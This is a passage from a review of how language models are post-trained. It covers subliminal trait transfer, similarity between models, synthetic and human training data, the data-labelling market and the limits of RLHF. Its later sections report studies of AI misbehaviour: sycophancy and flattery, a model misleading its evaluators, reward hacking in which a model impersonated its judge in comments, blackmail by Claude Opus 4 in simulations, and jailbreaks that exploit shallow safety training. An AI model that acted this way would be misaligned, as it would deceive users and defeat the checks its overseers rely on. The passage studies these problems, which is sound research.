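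Later work on reasoning showed that imitation can improve more than style. The *s1* and *LIMO* models improved at competition mathematics, and a confident tone could not have produced these gains because the problems had known answers. The worked solutions used in training showed each step, which gave the models a procedure to copy, though they still needed the underlying knowledge from pretraining.

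With enough data, imitation can supply knowledge too. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) skipped ordinary pretraining and trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model from random weights on instruction data, much of it written by larger models. The final version used 103 billion tokens per pass, hundreds of times more than the 2023 imitation models used. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, compared with 73.7% for the slightly larger Qwen 3.5 2B, but on harder competition problems it scored 48.4% to Qwen's 55.7%.

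### Traits that the data never mentions

A student can also acquire traits that nobody could find by reading the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one copy of the model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining responses and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. Training raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

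Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry such a preference. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction. That shift makes the teacher favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce the altered numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all the effect disappeared.

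This explanation also accounts for the main condition on the effect, that teacher and student share a starting model. The same preference corresponds to a different shift in a different model, with different side effects on numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured the increase in those cases.

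| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually weak. Sharing a starting model matters less when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, part of the signal was not very hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. Ignoring the names greatly reduced the transfer.

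Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In the wolf experiment, the 50.4% figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed Qwen's default opening instruction at test time. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the model. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

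Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words answered ordinary instructions unrelated to that skill. A student built on the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below the teacher. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

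Filtering the text for mentions of a trait can't prevent this, since the text need not contain any. Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk but conflicts with the advice to choose a teacher whose answers resemble what the student would write. Methods that train a model on its own output meet the condition by design. Developers can still test the finished student for traits they know the teacher has. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

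### Different models, similar answers

Variety can also shrink across models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Two texts score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

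Those scores look high because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, but so did 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests. The river metaphor is also ancient, and its popularity might just reflect how people write, since there are no human answers to compare it with.

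In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people, and models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. Repeated answers from a single model were even more similar, at 0.857. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could affect the scores. The researchers ruled out length as an explanation for repetition within a model, but did not check whether it explained the similarity between models.

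Whether models are becoming more alike depends on how similarity is measured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that creative answers from different model families moved closer in meaning over three years. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures. The distance between models fell by 10% on the embedding measure but grew by 9.6% when answers were matched sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with human judgements of meaning. The distance changed significantly on 21 measures, and it grew on 14 of those. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on most measures.

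The evidence from very short answers is also mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers and found that newer releases from six large developers tended to give more common answers. The trend was much weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when small models and flagship models were analyzed separately. The newest Claude models moved away from the most common answers.

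Preference training appears to be one cause of the similarity. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training stages. The embedding distance between the models' answers fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so overlapping preference data may explain part of the change. AI judges with the same biases could also make models from different developers more alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared or synthetic training data as another possible cause, but developers disclose too little about their data to test this.

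Prompting can recover some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues added instructions such as asking for a metaphor that most models would not choose. With the strongest instruction, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

### Which checks work

Good evidence supports verification as a protection against wrong answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) showed that selecting synthetic examples with a verifier can prevent collapse. But in Luo and colleagues' experiments, Self-Instruct data lowered the scores even though every method used the same verifier. A verifier can confirm that an answer is right and still fail to detect that the model keeps writing the same kind of question.

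A check can repair examples as well as reject them. For *Mimir*, a Gemma model audited about a million conversations from OpenHermes, a public instruction dataset. It left 46.0% unchanged, replaced flawed answers in 45.7% and discarded 8.3%. The same model wrote and approved the replacements, so it probably missed errors that it tends to make. The researchers did not test how much the audit alone improved the trained model.

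Diversifying generated data helps when it targets what the model lacks. Luo and colleagues tested a method that varies the wording of generated data, and its average scores were almost identical to those from human-written problems alone. In a separate test of text prediction, sampling more randomly did not stop the model from getting worse with each round. Removing the targeting of weak skills from KITE lowered Llama 3 8B's average from 45.2% to 43.2%, while removing its added randomness lowered the average only to 44.9%. Qiu and colleagues also found that models tend to say similar things in different words, and a filter that compares wording, like Self-Instruct's, would let this repetition through.

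Adding fresh human text has the strongest theoretical support, and it works even when nobody can tell the human text from the generated text. None of these checks reliably stops subliminal learning, because correct, varied answers can still pass on the teacher model's traits.

Human text is also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid crowd workers to respond to three prompts, intending to use the answers as a human baseline. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use them.

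## What do people still supply?

For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the responses and made the comparisons. In the open recipes documented since 2024, models do most of this work. People still supply a great deal, but much of it is material they produced for other purposes, such as office files, search queries and questions to a chatbot.

### Documented recipes

In 2024, NVIDIA was among the first developers to align a large model, Nemotron-4 340B, almost entirely with synthetic data. According to its technical report, NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for instruction tuning and half for preference training.

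Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI used more human writing in Tülu 3. Its sources included the Aya dataset, which volunteers wrote in dozens of languages, and No Robots, which paid annotators wrote. The institute then adapted the recipe for its OLMo 2 models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reran the OLMo 2 version, which has 866,138 instruction examples and 378,301 preference pairs.

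*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the instruction data for OLMo 3, the institute's next model family, at 2.1 million examples. Real users wrote the requests in about one in seven of these, which came from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. Several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, wrote the answers in the full set, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). For many of the preference pairs, the developers used a method called Delta Learning, which needs no AI judge. They paired a stronger model's response with a weaker model's and labelled the stronger model's response as better.

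The newest of these recipes is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. To train the models on office work, the developers collected public files, mostly PDFs and spreadsheets. A program generated a random plan for each task, including the occupation, difficulty and type of document to deliver. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then read the plan and any files and wrote a request in the form of an internal memo. Three teacher models carried out the tasks, and Kimi K3 produced two-thirds of the recorded solutions.

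For research conversations, the developers started from MS MARCO, a dataset of real search queries. A model rewrote 565,000 of them in five ways, for example as a comparison or a question about an underlying mechanism. Models then played both the user and the assistant.

One pipeline started with only the name of a field, such as flight booking. A model designed a database for the field, filled it with records and wrote software tools for using it. It then wrote tasks, each with a reference solution and a program to check the result. A task was kept only if the solution ran and the checking program accepted the resulting database but rejected the original one. The last condition ruled out checking programs that would give credit for doing nothing.

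| Recipe | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | About 20,000 annotated examples | Over 98% of the alignment data |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | About 110,000 examples from Aya and No Robots, among other material | Most of the other responses, and the preference labels |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 2025 | 302,406 examples with chatbot users' requests | Most responses and the preference pairs |
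| *K2-Horizon*, public office files, 2026 | About 115,000 files | The requests and 329,200 solutions |
| *K2-Horizon*, research conversations, 2026 | 1.01 million search queries | About 2.8 million more queries and 1.84 million conversations |

Most of the human material in the last three rows is not annotation in the ordinary sense, because the people who wrote it were not writing training data. WildChat's users wanted answers, and the office workers were doing their jobs. This material still affects the result. When the *K2-Horizon* developers asked models to make up the data behind a workplace task, the models produced simplistic, one-line records. The records were richer when the models drew on web searches and other outside tools.

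People also write instructions for automated systems. For science problems, the developers gave a coding agent a written file of procedures, which it followed in a loop without supervision. The agent turned problems from Stack Exchange, research papers and other sources into 9,220 tasks with automatic checks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a Qwen model, guided by a constitution, to write new responses to 483,000 existing prompts. Generating them took about 160 hours of processor time. The new human work went mainly into the constitution and into inspecting outputs to improve the accompanying prompt.

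### Where the count starts

Llama 3 Instruct wrote the Magpie datasets from an empty user turn, after Meta had tuned it on more than 10 million examples. Xu and colleagues describe the datasets as made "without any human intervention", which is true of the 820 hours of processor time the model took to write them, but not of the earlier tuning.

Whether such a recipe uses human data depends on which of two things one counts. Fresh annotation is what people produce for the new model. Ancestral annotation also includes what people produced for every earlier model that contributed to it:

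$$A(m) = F(m) \cup \bigcup_{t \in T(m)} A(t)$$

Here $F(m)$ is the set of items that people annotated for model $m$, and $A(m)$ is the set of all annotated items in its ancestry. $T(m)$ contains the models that wrote or judged $m$'s training data, and any tuned model its training started from. The union $\cup$ counts a shared item only once.

| Recipe | Fresh annotation | Annotation anywhere in the ancestry |
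|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Responses to 12,725 prompts and rankings for 33,207 | The same, because GPT-3 was a base model |
| Llama 3 8B trained on Magpie data, 2024 | None | People's share of the more than 10 million examples behind Llama 3 Instruct |

These recipes rank in opposite orders under the two counts. InstructGPT used about 46,000 annotated prompts, and the Magpie model used none. But if people had supplied only one in 200 of Meta's examples, the Magpie model would depend indirectly on 50,000 human-supplied examples, more than InstructGPT used. The true share is probably far higher, since Yasunaga and colleagues describe Meta's data as including millions of human annotations.

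A developer planning a budget needs the fresh count, because someone else has already paid for the rest. If 1,000 new models learn from Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's 10 million examples come to only 10,000 per model. The ancestral count matters for judging whether developers could have managed without annotators, because removing those examples would affect all 1,000 models. It applies even to a recipe with no alignment stage. *It's All Training* (2026) trains a model in a single stage on synthetic text, which leaves no later step for annotators to work on, but an earlier model still had to write that text.

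Nobody can work out the ancestral count for most current models. The *K2-Horizon* developers published their own pipelines, but they say the makers of other open-weight models rarely release their data. Chinese developers, whose models served as teachers for *K2-Horizon*, buy human work. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Huxiu's Chinese industry account, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), describes an app founder who was tempted by what DeepSeek and other developers would pay for records of how people used the app.

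### What developers buy

Mercor, founded in 2023, hires professionals as contractors to produce training data. It had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of this came from makers of foundation models. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

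Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) puts this at about two-thirds of the total, or roughly $410 million over the six months. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that by August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. This averages about $133 each a day, so many were probably working only part of the day.

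The most detailed description of the work comes from ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Many of them write rubrics, which list the criteria a good response should meet. Developers can turn these rubrics into a training reward. Others grade the rubrics, score responses against them, or write an ideal response. Some also explain each step towards that response in the style of a model's internal reasoning.

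Developers want rubrics because most professional work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement, has no automatic test like running a piece of code to see whether it works. A rubric puts a professional's standard into a form that a model can apply many times.

Some developers want only tasks that their models still fail, so workers have to find them. These tasks can be hard to find because models often fail in unexpected ways. For example, a model that can answer advanced physics questions may tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet.

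The most elaborate projects simulate a workplace. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams, gives them email accounts and calendars, and has them act out a business project. In one project, a fictional mining company had to decide whether to enter the data-centre business. A team may produce 100 or more documents, and one worker recalled several 16-hour days of writing them. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails, along with rubrics and ideal responses for them.

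Some of this human work is partly done by AI. Data companies monitor their contractors' computers and forbid AI use, but they also shorten deadlines. One retail specialist's time for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to change her prompts so that the chatbots couldn't answer them, and then asked another chatbot to make the prompts sound less like AI. A developer might still record such prompts as fresh human annotation.

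### Expertise, or more of everything?

The usual explanation for this growth, given by Huxiu, is that demand has moved from labels to tasks, simulated environments and programs that check results. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, goes further, arguing that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion, so the claim is partly a sales pitch. Alternatively, developers may be spending more on every kind of data, including expert work.

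If demand had moved, expert work should have grown while cheap, high-volume work shrank. If spending had simply risen, both should have grown.

There is good evidence that the expensive end of the market for human data is growing. In 2022, Honovich and colleagues put the cost of human annotation at $0.50 or more per example. In China, sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a complex work task. In the United States, recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Handshake AI, one of Mercor's competitors, employs about 800 experts full-time.

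But cheap work has not disappeared. Another Chinese report, Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until it paid 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 US cents) an item. About 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the rest were padding. One worker in the ifeng interviews, a former online tutor, marked to the millisecond when people started and stopped speaking in short recordings. Another recorded himself asking a chatbot for an exercise plan while banging pots in his kitchen.

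Pay rates do not settle whether developers are competing for scarce expertise. If they were, rates should be rising, but nearly all the Mercor workers in the interviews said that pay fell as projects went on. One took a project much like her first for $8 an hour less. Rates for similar work also vary widely. On 4 December 2026, median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. But many educated people are struggling to find jobs, which has increased the supply of workers and could hold pay down even while demand rises.

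Mercor's growth also doesn't measure growth in the whole market, because some of its new business may have come from competitors. Its figures imply revenue of about $360 million in 2025. Its rival Surge AI had already taken in about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes estimate that Huxiu cites. Separating the two explanations properly would require data on total spending by type of work over several years, which developers don't publish.

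The available evidence fits a mixture of the two. Developers have added a lot of expert work, but there is no sign that they have stopped buying routine work. Total spending has very probably risen, even though models now write most of the training examples in the open recipes.

Expert work may also be automated. Mercor's teams spend days inventing a company, while one of the *K2-Horizon* pipelines builds a working environment from just the name of a field. Nobody has compared the two kinds of environment as training data. Mercor has itself bought Deeptune, a start-up that recreates business software for AI agents to practise on.

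Developers have also become more careful buyers. They now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Human checking can also fail. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that people had vetted, after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined.

### Judgements that an accurate model cannot supply

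Suppose a model could predict exactly how any expert or member of the public would judge a response. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or hold authority. These roles help show which human judgements developers would still need.

There is no correct answer to whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne argues that developers are entitled to choose because the product is theirs. Annotators who judge tone are applying the designers' preferences to individual responses. An accurate model could do this just as well, but the designers would still have to decide what tone they want.

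Whether an assistant has given the right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact. Annotators provide evidence about it, and they should be experts. A model that was reliably right could replace them, but someone would still need independent evidence that it was right. For a new medicine, that evidence would come from clinical trials.

Judging offensiveness also requires evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne recommends using a representative group of annotators and recording the proportion who object, not just the majority's verdict. An accurate model of the community could supply that proportion, but standards change, so developers would have to keep asking real people to check that the model was still accurate.

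Political controversies are different. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether a widely used assistant should decline to state it affects the public, and Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say in that decision. Annotators can have authority over such a decision only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by what they decide.

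How the developer should handle a disagreement with the annotators depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the developer's judgement, the developer can overrule them. If they are providing evidence, the developer should reconsider, but may have better evidence against their view. If they have authority, the developer has a reason to comply even while believing they are wrong.

A perfect forecast of the annotators' vote would not create that obligation, because nobody would have taken part in the decision and the developer would still control whether to run the forecast and how to use it. Similarly, accurate polls would not entitle a government to cancel an election.

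Coyne's argument depends on the view that it matters who decides, apart from what they decide. A developer who cares only about results may reject that view and say nothing is lost if the result is the same. Even that developer would have to hold some real votes to check whether the forecasts were accurate, and people who deliberate together might reach a decision that their earlier opinions did not predict.

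A few human decisions might be enough to guide a model's judgement across many cases. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles once and a model applies them to millions of individual responses. This works best when the principles are specific. A principle such as "avoid harm" leaves the difficult cases open, and the model then decides them based on what it absorbed in pretraining. To keep its authority over those cases, the group would have to review some of them and revise the principles.

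The market for expert data supplies hardly any of this kind of judgement. Mercor chooses its contractors for their professional knowledge, so they are well suited to giving evidence about what good work looks like. But they usually don't know which company they are working for or what their answers will be used for, and managers can remove them for working too slowly. Coyne warns that a developer might present annotators as independent while controlling their judgements, and so appear to share responsibility that it has kept.

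## Where does learning from examples and preferences fall short?

Annotators make mistakes, and a model trained on their judgements learns some of them. Better labels, from people or from an accurate AI judge, would fix that. But the standard pipeline has other weaknesses that come from how training uses the labels, and these would remain even if every label were right.

### Approval is not correctness

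Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. It often increases during preference training, the stage meant to improve behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose that, for some prompt, a share $p$ of the starting model's responses endorse the user's false belief. If reinforcement learning reaches the ideal solution of its objective, the new share is

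$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that endorse the belief, $m_0$ is the same average over the others, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If 20% of responses endorse the belief and each scores 0.1 points more than the rest, their share rises to 40% with $\beta$ at 0.1, and to 97% with $\beta$ at 0.02, OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, so the shift is smaller.

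The extra 0.1 points come from labels that favour agreement, and optimisation then enlarges this bias. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps are common and that they predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes too far in claiming that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy. It argues that a choice between two responses doesn't record the reasons for it, so agreeing with the user remains an easy substitute for quality. But if labels consistently favoured correct answers over agreeable ones, then by the formula above, training would reduce sycophancy.

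The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

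The checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It later promised to add such a test and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

More worryingly, preference training may make models better at persuading people of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. After the model was trained with a reward model built from chatbot users' votes, evaluators accepted its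 answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later found serious faults in the set-up. It reports that the training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 each. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model also never saw the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance to earn reward by answering correctly.

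The re-examination used Llama 3.1, restored the full stories and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The re-examination covered only one of the three original settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. The original result is better read as a warning about rewards from a judge that cannot see the evidence.

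Shapira and colleagues propose countering sycophancy directly by subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. This doesn't remove the existing sycophancy, and a developer needs some way to detect when a response endorses a false belief. An AI judge that could do so reliably, and that rewarded correctness over agreement, would fix much of the problem at its source.

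### A reward can be optimised too far

Correct labels do not guarantee a correct reward model, because the reward model also has to score responses unlike any it trained on. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each of the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which defined true quality in this experiment, rose, levelled off and then fell.

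One of their methods was to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. With this method, true quality followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the responses have moved from those of the starting model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 points when $d$ is 5 and falls to zero when $d$ reaches 10. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets.

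The labels in this experiment came straight from the model that defined quality, so annotators' mistakes can't explain the fall.

The problem remains when an AI judge is used directly, with no separate reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging its solutions. They used the known answers only to measure progress. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising.

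The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, as in ordinary preference labelling, made the hacking start sooner.

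Developers can delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the damage, though in their experiments it worked no better than stopping earlier. Stopping at the right time requires someone to notice that true quality has started to fall, which is hard for an essay or a research plan because there is no answer key. Developers can also label the model's latest responses and retrain the reward model, but further training may expose new errors. Better labels delay over-optimisation but don't remove its cause, which is strong optimisation of an imperfect score.

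### Examples leave the motive open

Suppose 1,000 labels are meant to reward an assistant for telling the truth, but the labellers made 50 mistakes. An assistant that always tells the truth fits 950 of the labels, while one that says whatever the labellers would accept fits all 1,000. Correcting the 50 mistakes removes that advantage, but both assistants then fit every label, so the data still doesn't favour the honest one. They behave differently only later, on a question where the truth and the answer labellers would accept differ. A motive, in this argument, is just the rule that determines behaviour in new situations, so the argument doesn't depend on whether models have inner lives.

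In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) discuss the danger that a highly capable model trained on human judgements might learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

Models can perform alike on one test and differently on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same examples to decide whether one sentence implies another. Only random details, such as the order of the examples, varied between copies. On ordinary test questions, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66%, because the copies had learned different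 rules that the ordinary test did not reveal.

BERT is tiny compared with current models, but they too can turn out differently after similar training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reran the OLMo 2 recipe in 2026 and found that the resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. The gap between training and use can also be much wider than in these tests, as when Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulations of office work.

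Pretraining makes some rules much easier to learn than others, so a model won't pick among competing rules at random. Developers can also add examples on which the rules give different answers. Sentences about doctors and lawyers, for instance, would probably have fixed BERT's fault. But developers have to think of a competing rule before they can write examples to exclude it, and labellers who can't distinguish a true answer from a plausible one can't label the examples needed to exclude the wrong rule.

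### Training can be shallow

Lin and colleagues found that tuning changes word choices mostly near the start of a response. The safety of a response can therefore depend heavily on its opening words.

Safety training can achieve a good score by changing little more than the first few words of a response, because a base model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the untuned Llama 2 7B was given harmful requests, starting its response with "I cannot fulfill" reduced the share of harmful responses from about 69% to about 5%.

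The same tendency helps attackers. When the researchers started the tuned model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful response about 42% of the time.

They also tested a fix, adding training examples in which a response starts to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. The 42% fell to about 3%. The added examples covered a new kind of situation, but the labels were no more accurate than before. This suggests that developers can fix at least this form of shallowness within the pipeline.

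Tuning can also be shallow in that a little further training may undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues tuned models towards a behaviour, such as answering safely or writing positive film reviews, and then tuned them on a smaller amount of data showing the opposite. The behaviour weakened quickly, and the initial drop was steeper in models that had received more of the original tuning. Larger models and models with more pretraining also reverted more easily.

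They explain this by comparing training to compressing several datasets into one model. When new training disturbs the model, it loses most on the smallest dataset, and alignment data is tiny compared with pretraining data. Behaviour learned in pretraining is therefore more stable than behaviour learned in alignment.

These experiments show why a model's alignment may not survive later tuning for an unrelated purpose. They don't show that alignment wears off in use, because they deliberately pushed the models back toward their earlier behaviour. A developer can mix safety examples into every later stage of its own training, but can't control what other people do with a model once its weights are public. More accurate preference labels wouldn't help, because the weakness is in how firmly training fixes a behaviour, and better labels only change which behaviour it rewards.

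### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer a warm, humanlike reply and 40% prefer a plain one. The Bradley-Terry model converts this split into a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Ideal reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the warm reply by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a model that started out giving each reply half the time would almost never give the plain one after training, even though 40% of labellers prefer it.

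Weaker optimisation doesn't solve this. With $\beta$ at 1, the model would give the warm reply to a random 60% of users. Only 52% of users would then get the style they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone got the warm reply. The reward contains no information about who is asking, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't add it.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examine how much people differ by analysing statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who each described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%.

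The low figures don't necessarily show disagreement. Only 23% asked for kindness or helpfulness, but just six people objected to it. The statements averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers. Disagreement was concentrated in a few areas. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57% were in favour and 33% against. About 11% mentioned guardrails, with 65% of them in favour and 23% against. Some of the opponents considered guardrails censorship.

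Respondents disagreed somewhat even about what truthfulness means. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted several worldviews given equal weight, and others wanted facts however unpopular. On a contested question, these groups might choose different responses as more truthful, and a reward model would treat their choices as conflicting measurements of one quality.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that comparisons can't capture preferences that depend on context, such as wanting an AI not to sound human unless asked. This seems overstated. A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can learn such exceptions if the training prompts include them. But it can't learn that two users would like different answers to an identical prompt.

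After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Letting users adjust the model's manner deals with differences over warmth or length, but it doesn't settle what the model should refuse to do for anyone, because one person's choice about refusals can affect others.

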